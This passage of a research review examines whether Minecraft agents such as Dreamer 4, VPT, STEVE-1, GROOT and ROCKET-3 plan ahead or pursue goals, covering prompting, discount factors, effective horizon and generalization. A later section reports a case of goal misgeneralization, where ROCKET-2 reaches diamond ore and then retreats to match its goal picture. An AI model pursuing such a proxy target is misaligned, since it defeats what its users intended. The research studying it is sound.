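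Dreamer 4's diamond rate is based on seven successful episodes. The same agent without practice in the world model had none in 1,000. If the two agents were equally good, one of them would get all seven diamonds by chance about once in 64 times, so practice probably helped. The evidence is much stronger for iron pickaxes, where practice raised the success rate from 16.9 to 29 percent. Practice also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17 minutes to 13.3.

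### Twenty-five prompts

Dreamer 4 didn't have to work out the order of the crafting chain. During the test, the researchers gave it task names, one after another, from a fixed list of 25 lines:

| Stage | Tasks, in order |
|---|---|
| Wood | mine 10 logs; make 20 planks; make and place a crafting table; make 4 sticks; make and use a wooden pickaxe |
| Stone | mine 3 cobblestone; make 4 planks; make and place a crafting table; make 4 sticks; make and use a stone pickaxe |
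| Iron | mine 3 iron ore and 8 cobblestone; make 4 planks; make and place a crafting table; make a furnace; smelt 3 ingots; make 2 sticks; make and use an iron pickaxe |
| Diamond | mine diamonds until the episode ends |

The list includes most of the planning that the task requires. Its first line is 10 logs, twice the minimum for the chain, which leaves wood for more sticks and crafting tables underground. The agent also never has to remember where it left its table, because it makes a new one for each pickaxe.

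The reward in imagination also depended on the current task, so when the agent practiced mining logs, it learned to get logs regardless of their later use. In DreamerV3, the value of a later item could spread back through the critic to the wood it required. Dreamer 4 estimates value separately for each task, so its training gave logs no added value for leading to diamonds, and only the task list connects the two.

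For the agent that combined the world model with cloning, adding task names raised the success rate from 38.4 to 89.4 percent for the stone pickaxe and from 0.1 to 16.9 percent for the iron pickaxe. Practice in the world model then added less than one percentage point for the stone pickaxe and 12 for the iron one. Some of the benefit of the names may come from clearer training, since they identify what the recorded player was doing. But most of Dreamer 4's progress through the chain depends on being given the next task.

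Dreamer 4 does worst at the search for diamonds, which is the longest part of the task but has only one line in the list of prompts. About one in 41 episodes that produced an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond, although on average more than 45 minutes remained. VPT's reward-trained agent managed about one in four, in episodes that lasted 10 minutes. The comparison isn't a fair test of goal pursuit, since VPT had practiced in over a million real episodes, while Dreamer 4 learned from contractors' recordings that contain few diamonds. Still, Dreamer 4 succeeds more often where the prompts divide the work into small pieces than where they leave it to the agent.

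This makes Dreamer 4 a better player than DreamerV3 in many respects but weaker evidence for goals that arise from training. Dreamer 4 learned to carry out short instructions skillfully, but its researchers supplied the plan. DreamerV3 received no instructions during play and had to find the order of steps itself, guided by the milestone rewards. Hafner and colleagues list automatically discovering goals that break up long tasks as a direction for future work.

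### Successors and replications

Several groups began rebuilding Dreamer 4 in 2026, but they have focused more on the world model than on the agent. *Dreamer-MC* is an open version of the Minecraft world model, released with only the code for running it. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) reports that in July a small team backed by the company Reactor published a complete pipeline for training such a model. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* reproduces every phase, including practice in imagination, but its published agent catches a ball in a cup instead of playing Minecraft. None of these projects has yet independently checked the diamond result.

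Researchers have retrained DreamerV3 more often, usually as a baseline. *Embodied Graph* (2026) compares it with an agent whose world model represents objects and the relations between them. That agent did better in Minecraft, especially on items far along the crafting chain. Both agents trained for only 5 million steps, a twentieth of the original number, so the comparison mainly shows how fast they learn.

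*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reported the clearest improvement on Dreamer 4's diamond rate. Its agent, Mirror, first generates a short video of what should happen next, and a separate network then infers the keys and mouse movements that would make it happen. Trained on recordings of human play, Mirror found a diamond in 5.5 percent of episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. Mirror's rate, like Dreamer 4's, comes from seven successes, but in 128 episodes.

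In another version, the network that chooses the actions learned from scratch by trying to follow the generated videos in the game, without rewards or recorded human actions. After about 10 million steps, it made a stone pickaxe in 72.7 percent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 15.6 percent, but it found no diamonds. After the same amount of practice, DreamerV3 had made iron pickaxes in 1.7 percent of episodes, despite its easier controls. Mirror had longer episodes and could continue after dying, but Ryu and colleagues found that it still did much better than DreamerV3 under DreamerV3's rules.

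This result complicates the argument that long tasks need reward. Mirror's agent, like VPT, got its direction from human play. Its video generator had learned from that play and could show the agent what a competent player would do next, so the agent only had to learn how to do it.

Mirror also needed outside help to pursue a goal for an hour. Ryu and colleagues report that their video generator could handle tasks of three to five minutes without being given subgoals, but not the whole diamond task. Like Dreamer 4, Mirror followed prompts for one subgoal at a time. A hand-written program chose each prompt based on the agent's inventory, its health and whether it had a menu open. Ryu and colleagues had to write this program themselves because Hafner and colleagues hadn't published what makes Dreamer 4 move on to the next prompt.

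Agents that plan with general language models now do far better than any of these. In *EviCraft* (2026), the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a diamond in 72 percent of runs when it could use only what it had perceived in the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that went well beyond diamonds and beat the game. Like Voyager, though, these agents knew the recipes before they started playing.

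Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, combined an agent much like DreamerV3 with a language model. They trained the agent to follow short written instructions, using descriptions of its own past play. They tested it on their own version of the diamond task, which they scored on a different scale from Hafner and colleagues'. The agent earned 8.2 by itself, compared with 8.6 for an ordinary DreamerV3 agent. It earned 11.7 when GPT-4o told it what to do, which suggests that the trained policy was weak at choosing what to do next.

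The extra training could have caused this improvement, so Tang and colleagues also trained versions with meaningless instructions. The version given random strings in place of real descriptions scored only 8.3, so the content of the instructions mattered. GPT-4o scored 10.4 when it chose the actions directly, which suggests that much of the gain came from GPT-4o's knowledge of the game. The reward-trained agent could already carry out many of the necessary actions, but it earned more when something else chose the next subgoal.

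## How far ahead these agents look

Tang and colleagues' agent earned more reward when a language model chose its subgoals, which suggests that its own policy wasn't looking very far ahead. The number of actions in a task depends mostly on the controls, yet task length is the usual evidence that Minecraft agents do look far ahead. A diamond pickaxe takes a proficient person upwards of 24,000 actions, and VPT, whose episodes ended after 10 minutes, made one in 12,000 or fewer. Other measures of how far ahead an agent looks range from a fraction of a second to the whole game, and only some of them relate to goals.

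### What counts as an action

A person makes one decision to hold down the attack button for three seconds and cut a log, while a policy that chooses afresh at every step has to make that choice 60 times in a row. The table shows how much easier this becomes for a policy that presses the button at random half the time if it has fewer chances to let go, although the tree and the plan are the same:

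| Decisions per second | Presses needed for a log | Chance of success at random | Decisions in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ | 24,000 |
| 5 | 15 | about 1 in 33,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 1,200 |

A tendency to repeat the previous action has a similar effect. At 20 decisions per second, holding the button for three seconds takes 60 presses in a row. A policy that presses it 90 percent of the time completes all 60 in 0.2 percent of attempts. At 99 percent it succeeds in 55 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent in 94 percent. VPT could learn this tendency from its videos without learning what logs are for.

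Hafner and colleagues removed some of this difficulty by hand for DreamerV3. They made blocks easier to break. They also found that the game ignored a jump command lasting only one step, so they had the environment hold the key for 200 milliseconds, which let the agent jump with a single decision.

The figure of 24,000 therefore mainly reflects how hard it is to get a diamond pickaxe by chance through pressing buttons, and is a poor measure of how much of the route an agent has to foresee.

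### The reach of a discount factor

The discount factor γ is a more direct measure, because it determines how much a future reward counts in training. A reward n steps away has a weight of γⁿ. Researchers often summarize an agent's horizon as 1/(1 − γ) steps, the delay at which the weight has fallen to about 37 percent. Baker and colleagues used 0.999 for VPT's reinforcement learning, which gives 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 use 0.997, which gives 333 steps, or 17 seconds.

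The table applies these factors to some typical delays. The first two are the differences between the contractors' median times.

| Stretch of the game | Steps | Weight at 0.999 (VPT) | Weight at 0.997 (Dreamer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table to wooden tools | 420 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Wooden tools to stone tools | 1,400 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Iron pickaxe to diamond | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0000000000001 |
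| Fresh start to diamond | 24,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻³² |

At the start of an episode, the diamond has practically no weight for any of these agents. In training, the early steps are worthwhile because they lead to the next milestone, which is usually close enough to count. But during the search for the first diamond, an agent earns no intermediate rewards, apart from any it has not yet collected, such as the one for coal.

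The tiny weight on a distant reward matters most when the agent has to give something up to get it. In VPT's scheme, a diamond is worth 8/3 points and each of the first 11 pieces of cobblestone is worth 1/11. A diamond more than about 3,400 steps (2.8 minutes) away is worth less than one of those pieces now. DreamerV3 loses 0.01 points for each heart of health. If the heart doesn't grow back, it isn't worth losing for a diamond more than about 1,530 steps (77 seconds) away. An agent that perfectly maximized its discounted reward would turn down both trades, even though a person who wanted diamonds would accept them.

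When an agent has nothing to give up, the discount factor may not change its best course of action. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a row of 50 states that has an exit at each end. They chose the rewards so that heading for the left exit is best at every discount factor, although a lower factor shrinks the value of getting there. An agent with an iron pickaxe has already collected most of the rewards that could compete with a diamond, so its situation is closer to this example than to the trades above.

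### How value travels back

An agent can learn to act for a distant reward without ever considering the whole route at once. In the simplest case, it estimates the value of each state from the state that follows:

V(sₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Suppose an agent with an iron pickaxe enters a cave, sees diamond ore and mines it. The first time, the agent raises its value estimate only for the moment just before the reward. The next time it sees ore, it raises the value of seeing ore too, because that now leads to a state with a higher value. Later the cave gains value, and eventually so does the tunnel that leads to it. Each estimate is based on only the next step, but together the estimates can connect the tunnel to the diamond.

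The real agents work with stretches longer than a single step, but not much longer. DreamerV3's imagined sequences last 15 steps, so information about a discovery 10,000 steps away would have to pass back through more than 600 sequences. VPT's algorithm also uses what happens after each action, but the weight on later events halves about every 13 steps, or two-thirds of a second. Both methods depend on value estimates for anything further off.

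These estimates have to be accurate enough to show which action is better, which becomes difficult when the reward is far away. Suppose a wrong move delays an agent by two steps. With VPT's discount factor and a reward of 1, the difference in value between the right and wrong moves is about 0.002 when the reward is 100 steps away. At 10,000 steps, it is about 0.00000009, or 20,000 times smaller, and the same network has to estimate both differences accurately.

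Van Seijen and colleagues tested whether this matters. A learner that stored a separate value for every state found the way to the left exit at every discount factor tested. Learners that shared what they learned between neighboring states failed below a certain discount factor, and this threshold rose as they grouped more states together. Making all the rewards 100 times larger didn't help, so small differences alone weren't the problem. The researchers attribute the failures to the mismatch between large differences in some states and tiny ones in others. Having the learners learn the logarithms of the values reduced this mismatch, and they then succeeded at much lower discount factors.

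Neural networks also share what they learn between states, so Minecraft agents probably face the same problem. Dreamer rescales its value estimates, but its formula mainly compresses large numbers and barely changes those near zero, so it can't replace the logarithms. A critic that could barely detect a far-off diamond would explain DreamerV3's low diamond rate, but so would a poor ability to search caves.

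A short discount scale therefore doesn't prove that an agent is short-sighted, and an agent can reach a distant goal without having learned to value the early steps for leading there. Once VPT's reward-trained agent had an iron pickaxe, it may have kept digging because its value estimates favored going deeper, even long before any diamond was near. It may also have been imitating people, who usually keep digging once they have an iron pickaxe.

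### What fits in memory

Memory also limits foresight. VPT's 6.4-second memory window is long enough to cover chopping two logs, but a 10,000-step search would last 78 times as long as that window and 52 times as long as Dreamer 4's 9.6-second window. DreamerV3's running memory has no fixed window, but Hafner and colleagues train it on stretches of 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds, so it gets little direct training in retaining a fact for several minutes.

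Many plans don't need a long memory, because the inventory and surroundings show how far the agent has got. Memory length matters when the next move depends on something out of sight, such as a crafting table left on the surface or a tunnel the agent has already searched. An agent with a 6.4-second memory would have trouble searching a cave system methodically.

A short window therefore makes it hard for an agent to follow a plan from several minutes ago that left no trace on the screen. The agent could still return to the same goal repeatedly by responding to whatever is in view.

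### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why reinforcement learning solves some long games easily and fails at others. Their measure, the effective horizon, is based on a simple way of choosing a move. The learner tries every possible sequence of the next k actions m times, finishing each game with random actions. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result and repeats the process from the next step.

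The effective horizon is

H = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

where A is the number of available actions and mₖ is the smallest number of trials per sequence that gives the learner at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For a game of T steps, the learner needs T² × A^H steps of practice. In the worst case, a learner would have to try nearly all of the A^T possible sequences, so a game is much easier than its length suggests if H is much smaller than T.

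Suppose a game has two buttons and lasts 10 steps, and only one sequence of presses earns a reward. A player who gets the first press right and then presses at random will complete the sequence once in 512 games on average. The player therefore needs hundreds of trials to notice that the first press was right, and the effective horizon is about 1 + log₂ 512 = 10, the full length of the game.

If every correct press instead earns a point until the first mistake, and nothing earns points after that, then trying each button once is enough to find the right first press. The right button always earns something and the wrong one never does, so the effective horizon is 1. It is still 1 if the game gives all the points at the end, because finishing with random presses still reveals which first press was better. So the lack of partial credit makes a game hard, and a long delay before the reward doesn't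 by itself.

Holding a button for 60 steps to cut a log is a game of the first kind, with an effective horizon of about 60, though a person would call it one decision. The effective horizon measures how hard a solution is to discover, so it can be very large even when there is little to plan.

The measure also suggests that imitating videos helped VPT by letting it find the next reward through trial and error. Laidlaw and colleagues allow the learner to finish its trials with a pretrained policy instead of random actions. If that policy holds the attack button 99 percent of the time, a few trials are enough to show that pressing it is right, and the effective horizon for cutting a log drops from 60 to about 3.

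Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 short games and puzzles, including Atari games cut to 200 steps or fewer. The amount of training it predicted had a correlation of 0.81 with the amount that PPO, the standard algorithm, needed. The correlation was only 0.24 for the worst-case formula, which depends mostly on the length of the game. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon was at most 10.2. PPO solved this version in under 1.5 million training steps, while the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵.

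These games had no randomness, whereas a new Minecraft episode means a new world. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the definition to games with chance events:

H̄ = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δₖ²))

Here Δₖ is the smallest difference in value between the best and next-best actions at any point in the game, when the learner looks k steps ahead and assumes random play after that. A smaller difference takes more trials to detect.

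Neither paper calculates the effective horizon for Minecraft. An exact calculation isn't feasible because it requires a table of every state and what each action leads to. Such tables exist for games with tens of millions of states, but building them proved infeasible even for full-length Atari games, and a Minecraft world has vastly more possible arrangements of blocks than an Atari game has states.

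Researchers could in principle make an indirect estimate using SQIRL, a learning algorithm from the second paper that works without the table, by increasing its lookahead until it solved the task. But SQIRL learns what to do at each time step separately, from a new batch of episodes. Even with only 100 episodes per step, a 10-minute game would take 1.2 million episodes, nearly as many as VPT's entire reinforcement learning run. Measuring a small piece of the game would be more practical, such as making a stone pickaxe in one fixed world with crafting commands.

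Even then, the number might be misleading because the original definition ignores generalization. A policy that has learned to chop one tree can usually chop the next, and Minecraft agents depend heavily on this.

### Hidden prerequisites

Dependency depth counts the things an agent must obtain or do to reach the target. The longest path to a diamond pickaxe has 11 links: log, planks, sticks, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, iron ore, iron ingot, iron pickaxe, diamond and diamond pickaxe. This number stays the same whether the agent acts once or 20 times a second, and whether it crafts by mouse or by command. Finding a diamond adds one link, even if it takes 10,000 actions.

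*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work out prerequisites for themselves. Its 813 tasks have one to four parts each, and the instructions leave out necessary steps. For example, an agent may be told to mine a block but not that it first needs a tool. To make agents rely on general knowledge more than on memorized recipes, Ju and colleagues removed tasks that depend on peculiarities of Minecraft, keeping 1,497 of the original 3,382 as building blocks. A program checked whether the agent completed each part within three minutes.

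The agents were general models that take in text and images, not VPT or Dreamer. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the last two columns are calculated from its results.

| Parts | Whole task completed | Parts completed, on average | Expected if each part succeeded as often as a single-part task | Expected from the average for parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 56.7% | 60% | 32% |
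| 3 | 20.7% | 55.4% | 47% | 17% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 53.4% | 36% | 8% |

As tasks gained parts, the completion rate fell much faster than it would have if the agent had handled each part as well as it handled a single-part task. But nearly all of the extra difficulty appeared with the second part. After that, the agent's success rate on individual parts barely changed, and the rest of the decline is about what one would expect from having to complete more parts.

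When people reviewed the parts of tasks the model failed, the most common problem was navigation, and mistaking the goal accounted for only about a tenth of the failures. Lack of time probably wasn't decisive, because the multi-part tasks it completed took an average of 107 of the 1,800 available steps.

A longer memory also didn't solve the problem. Claude completed 23 percent of all tasks when it could see one past frame, about 41 percent with 10 or 20, and 37.6 percent with 50. Ju and colleagues suggest that old images may have interfered with its decisions. Newer models would probably do better on the benchmark, given that a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents has since beaten the whole game.

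### When one weak link decides the result

VPT's results show a similar decline, from an iron pickaxe in about 80 percent of episodes to a diamond in 20 percent and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Each figure is the previous one multiplied by the chance of completing the next stage:

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.025

Nearly all of the decline in VPT's success rate comes from the last two links in the chain, not from small failures adding up across all of them. VPT made an iron pickaxe, the ninth link, in 80 percent of episodes, which works out at about 97.6 percent per link. If the last two links had been as reliable, it would have made a diamond pickaxe in about 76 percent of episodes. Finding a diamond can take thousands of actions, while crafting the pickaxe takes only seconds once the materials and a table are at hand. The number of actions or links would not have predicted that both links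 would be so weak.

If making an iron pickaxe took 5,000 actions and any wrong one ruined the attempt, VPT could succeed 80 percent of the time only by making no more than about one error in 22,000 actions. VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution, so it must make far more errors than that, and must either correct most of them or make them where they do no harm. This gives some support to Soares's argument that an agent that reliably finishes a long task must keep returning to its target. But the target could be very close. An agent that releases the attack button too early may press it again because the tree is still there, which corrects the error but doesn't require planning for the pickaxe.

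### Links an agent supplies for itself

Of these measures, dependency depth is the most relevant to goal pursuit, because an agent seeks a subgoal for what it leads to. But the full depth of the task greatly overstates what the agents had to work out. A better measure is how many consecutive subgoals an agent can work out when no reward, instruction or demonstration points to them.

Even a task of 24,000 actions required these agents to link very few steps on their own. VPT was rewarded for every item on the path and had been trained on videos of people making most of them. Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 its subgoals by name. DreamerV3 had the least help, but even it rarely had to work out more than two or three steps before the next reward. Its longest stretch without a reward, the search for a diamond, takes many actions but is only one step.

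The other measures mostly describe difficulty. The number of actions and the effective horizon indicate how hard a solution is to find by trial and error, and success rates depend on skill, luck and the time limit. Discounting and memory are more relevant because they limit how an agent could pursue a distant goal, but an agent with a long memory and a discount factor close to 1 could still be following a routine.

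An agent that supplies a missing step isn't necessarily pursuing a goal, since with practice this can become a habit like any other step. A new target that requires different steps would be a better test, because the agent would have to leave out steps it had always taken.

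## Whether agents can be sent after other targets

VPT's reward-trained agent takes no instructions, so nobody can give it a new target. But VPT also includes a version trained to accept requests in English, and later agents accept pictures and video clips as well.

### Giving VPT an instruction

Minecraft players often talk while recording, and some announce what they are about to do. About 17,000 hours of VPT's training videos had captions. Baker and colleagues cut these videos into 30-second pieces and trained a copy of the foundation model to predict the player's actions from the screen and the words spoken during, just before and just after each piece. If players tend to do what they say, the model should learn to do what the words describe.

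The researchers tested seven sentences that each began "I'm going to" and named a goal: explore, find water, chop wood, collect seeds, collect dirt, dig as far as possible, and make a house. They ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each sentence.

The agent travelled significantly farther from its starting point when given the exploring and water sentences. It also collected more seeds, wood or dirt when told to. The seed sentence made it travel more too, perhaps because seeds come from grass and some biomes have no grass. If so, the agent was adapting its route to its surroundings, though a policy that keeps walking whenever it sees no grass would do the same.

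The agent didn't gather flowers or hunt when asked, although the foundation model sometimes does both unprompted. After watching recordings of the agent's play, the researchers weren't convinced that the house sentence brought it any closer to building a house.

Another test required no travel or searching. The researchers gave the agent an open crafting window and various materials, then told it what to make, for example "I'm going to craft a wooden axe". The instruction had no significant effect on what it crafted. The agent tended to make whatever players usually make next with those materials. When the researchers asked for a wooden pickaxe but the agent had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one.

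This looks like a learned routine triggered by the materials, but an agent trying to advance through the game would make the same choice, because a stone pickaxe is the better tool. The model may also have learned to ignore the words. Players craft early items in a fairly fixed order, so the materials predict the next item well, while the captions could be about anything. Asking for a stone shovel instead of a stone axe would be a fairer test, since neither is an upgrade over the other. Baker and colleagues concluded that their control over the agent was "too weak to be practically useful".

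### Goals taken from recorded play

Captions are unreliable because players don't always talk about what they are doing. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by labeling play with its results, a form of hindsight relabeling. The method picks a moment in a recording, such as a log breaking free, and treats the steps before it as an attempt to reach that moment. It then picks later moments as further goals, so the model also learns to switch goals. The player's intention doesn't matter, because even a recording of an accidental fall into a lake shows how to get into water.

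STEVE-1 receives each goal as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents 16 frames (0.8 seconds) of gameplay leading up to a chosen moment. The embeddings come from MineCLIP, a network trained to produce similar embeddings for a Minecraft clip and its description. A separate small network turns a written request into the embedding of a suitable clip. Lifshitz and colleagues started with a trained VPT policy, and the extra training cost only $60 in computing.

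Even so, the policy often ignored its goal and did what VPT would normally do. The researchers countered this by running the policy twice at every step, with and without the goal, and exaggerating the difference:

score = (1 + λ) × score with the goal − λ × score without it

The policy turns these scores into action probabilities, and λ sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose the policy has only two options, and the goal raises the probability of chopping a tree from 10 to 20 percent. With λ at 5, the probability becomes 94 percent. Values between 5 and 7 worked best, and with them the agent collected 15 times as much wood as it did with λ at zero. STEVE-1 follows instructions well partly because this calculation makes it less likely to do what it would usually do without a goal.

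Given a suitable request, STEVE-1 collected 4.4 times as much wood and 8.1 times as many seeds as the captioned version of VPT, in half the time. Lifshitz and colleagues report that it reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. But 11 of the 13 were single-step tasks, such as chopping a tree or digging a hole, that an agent can finish within two and a half minutes.

The researchers also compared starting policies, and the best was a VPT policy that had already been rewarded for items in the crafting chain. It was especially good at crafting and chopping trees, so reward training hadn't limited those skills to one fixed target.

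GROOT takes a video clip as its instruction. In training, one network compresses a clip into an embedding, and the policy uses the embedding to reproduce the player's actions. Training penalizes the embedding for carrying much more information than an observer could have guessed from the play so far. At test time, Cai and colleagues show GROOT a clip from a different biome and let it play. People compared 30-second recordings of GROOT and STEVE-1, and the resulting ratings gave GROOT about a 70 percent chance of winning a comparison.

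GROOT's embeddings seem to represent a player's actions as well as the player's goal. Clips of different activities mostly formed separate groups, but some overlapped. Cai and colleagues suggest that the overlap occurs when activities involve similar actions, such as chopping trees and harvesting crops, which both take repeated attacks.

GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs when researchers gave it two 6.4-second clips as instructions, one of digging down and one of mining horizontally. In the run they illustrate, it dug to the level where diamonds occur, kept mining there and found diamonds after about 11,000 steps. STEVE-1 got the same two-part instruction but found none in 25 runs, because it soon failed to maintain its depth and got stuck at the unbreakable bottom layer.

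GROOT persisted with this task far longer than the clips lasted. But the clips showed a way of mining that the researchers knew leads to diamonds, so GROOT may have been continuing to mine that way without seeking diamonds.

### New places

The tasks that researchers often call "unseen" can be new in several ways. The world, the wording of the request, or the combination of familiar skills may be new. The hardest case is making an item that the agent never crafted in training. VPT's seven sentences described ordinary activities, so for the most part only the worlds were new.

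The largest experiment on new places is by Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*. Their agent, ROCKET-3, receives a picture of the scene with the target outlined, taken from a different position from its own. A program generated about 100,000 training tasks:

1. It chose a random location and placed blocks or animals nearby.
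2. It moved the camera a random distance away, took a picture and outlined one object as the target.
3. It put the agent somewhere else in the area.
4. It gave a reward when the agent did what the task required, such as reaching the object, breaking it or shooting it with an arrow.

After the agent had learned from recordings of human play, reinforcement learning raised its average success rate from 7 to 28 percent, and its success rate at archery from under 1 percent to 28 percent. Policies without the earlier imitation failed, and training collapsed without a KL penalty, much as VPT's stalled without one. The agent learned to break distant blocks better from a mix of easy and hard tasks, with targets 20 to 60 blocks away, than from hard tasks alone.

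In a separate comparison, ROCKET-3 succeeded in 48 percent of tasks where the target was out of view at the start, while most other agents succeeded only when they could see it. The goal picture helps ROCKET-3 considerably by showing landmarks around the target. STEVE-1's success rate stayed near zero under the same reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues attribute this to language, which gives little guidance about where to find a hidden object.

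The researchers then tried ROCKET-3 outside Minecraft without further training, only translating its actions into the new controls. It collected more fruit in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game worlds, than the version trained only by imitation. It also did better than that version at finding and rescuing people in a realistic simulator and at driving a robot car to a ball, although the car sometimes hit obstacles and often failed over longer distances. Its ability to find a marked object isn't limited to Minecraft's terrain, but every task still involved finding one object and doing one thing to it.

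Results on hidden targets also depend on what information the agent's software can access. Many language-model agents use ready-made tools that can look up the location of an ore the agent has never seen. In *EviCraft*, three mid-sized language models reached a diamond in 76 to 94 percent of runs with such tools, but in only 32 to 40 percent when the tools were limited to what the agent had perceived. ROCKET-3 receives only images, so it can't find targets this way.

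An agent can also do well in familiar conditions while pursuing the wrong target. In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) found this with ROCKET-2, an earlier agent that also takes a picture with the target outlined as its goal. In training, the picture came from the same world as the recorded play, so the agent could often reach the target by moving until its own view matched the picture. Seo and Yoon separated reaching the target from matching the picture by taking the picture from far away. In one run, the agent found the target, some diamond ore, and approached it, then backed away until its view matched the picture.

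The paper's own agent, Attacca, trained on pictures from other worlds, so copying the view couldn't work. The table shows how often each agent succeeded, with 100 attempts per entry.

| Goal picture | ROCKET-2 | Attacca |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, close to the target | 75% | 89% |
| Same world, far from the target | 24% | 89% |
| Different world | 30% | 81% |

ROCKET-2's retreat from the ore closely resembles the CoinRun agent running past its coin. ROCKET-2 had to navigate competently to recreate the distant view, so its behavior fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. The third row may involve a different problem, because in Seo and Yoon's example ROCKET-2 lost track of the ore and walked past it. Attacca was also trained on labels for where the target was and whether the agent should be searching, approaching or interacting, so the new pictures may not explain all of its improvement.

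### New wordings and combinations

Dreamer 4 accepts only a fixed set of task names, but STEVE-1 accepts any text, so researchers can word the same request in different ways. STEVE-1 collected an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt when told to "get dirt" and 26.7 when told to "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt".

Repeating the request for dirt five times may help STEVE-1 only because the longer request produces an embedding closer to that of a real digging clip. The difference therefore doesn't show that STEVE-1 pursues dirt weakly, even though a person who wanted dirt wouldn't need the repetition. On some tasks, STEVE-1 also did better with a video goal than with a written one, which suggests that some information is lost when it converts text into an embedding.

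New combinations are a stronger test of whether an agent can work out subgoals. Lifshitz and colleagues asked STEVE-1 to make wooden planks, which requires collecting logs first, and to build a tower, which requires collecting blocks first. It could do each step separately, but it almost never succeeded when given only the final goal. When they told it to collect the materials and then switched to the final goal, it made planks in 70 percent of episodes and a tower in 50 percent.

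This may result from STEVE-1's training. In recordings that end with planks, the player usually has logs just beforehand, so the training data probably included few examples of someone starting from nothing with planks as the goal. In one exception, after enough training, STEVE-1 sometimes collected logs and built a small tower when given only a tower as its goal. The goal video showed a tower of logs, so STEVE-1 may have collected logs as material for the tower, or the wood in the clip may have prompted it to chop trees.

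Cai and colleagues also joined a clip of chopping trees to a clip of hunting animals. Given the combined clip, GROOT chopped trees in a forest and hunted on a plain, each about 60 percent as effectively as when it was given a clip of that activity alone. The same instruction could therefore produce either behavior, depending on the surroundings. But neither activity was a step toward the other, so GROOT didn't have to work out which to do first.

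Attacca attempted longer sequences, including one from an oak log to diamond ore to a crafting table and others that involved feeding a wolf and building a portal. It hadn't trained on these sequences, and each stage began where the last had ended, often with the next target out of view. Its completion rates were 54, 30 and 28 percent, compared with 8, 6 and 4 percent for ROCKET-2 after training on the same recordings. However, the researchers supplied each new goal when the previous stage was complete, and a script handled the cooking and crafting menus, so Attacca had to find and use each object but didn't have to work out why it was needed.

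### New items

Two recent projects each rewarded agents on a few tasks and then tested them on more than 800. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an agent called CrossHA on 30 tasks. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used only eight, including crafting a furnace, mining a birch log and killing a skeleton.

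Seo and Yoon tested this differently, giving Attacca recordings of seven kinds of target for each activity and leaving out three others. The table compares each agent's success rate on targets included in its most recent training with its success rate on targets left out.

| Agent | Activity | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossHA | Crafting | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| CrossHA | Mining | 70.7% | 40.0% |
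| CrossHA | Combat | 52.1% | 28.4% |
| GROW | Crafting | 92.5% | 68.2% |
| GROW | Mining | 90.0% | 59.2% |
| GROW | Combat | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Attacca | Mining | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Attacca | Hunting | 47.9% | 46.7% |
| Attacca | Placing blocks | 55.0% | 28.3% |

The agents did worse on most of the targets left out, but they still had considerable success. GROW's reward training covered eight tasks, and it also raised the agent's success rate on crafting tasks outside those eight from 21.3 percent to 68.2 percent.

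But that initial 21.3 percent also shows that the items weren't completely new to GROW. GROW and CrossHA had both first imitated recordings of human play, which probably included many of the same items. "Unseen" here means only that a task was left out of the reward training. Attacca has a similar problem because it started from the same trained network as ROCKET-2, which had already learned from other human play.

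For both CrossHA and GROW, performance dropped least on crafting when the target changed, perhaps because different items require much the same procedure. When Wu and colleagues asked GROW to make a cake, it had to pick the right recipe from a book full of other items. It succeeded half the time, up from 2 percent before reward training. An agent that can do this can make many items without knowing what each is for. GROW's tasks also start with prepared supplies, so it can craft an iron pickaxe without going through the many steps needed to get iron.

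An agent given a written goal may fail because it doesn't recognize a new target, even if it could have pursued it. Seo and Yoon point out that a written goal can name an object without showing what it looks like. In their mining tasks, JARVIS-VLA, which takes written goals, succeeded in 11.4 percent of those with familiar targets and none of those with unfamiliar ones.

None of these experiments tests the agent on an item it never saw anyone make. Researchers could test this by removing every recording of a player making a bucket, for instance, and then asking the agent for one. If the agent started with an empty inventory, it would also have to work out that it needs iron, and it would not have learned the sequence of steps for turning iron into a bucket.

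### Whether a supplied goal counts

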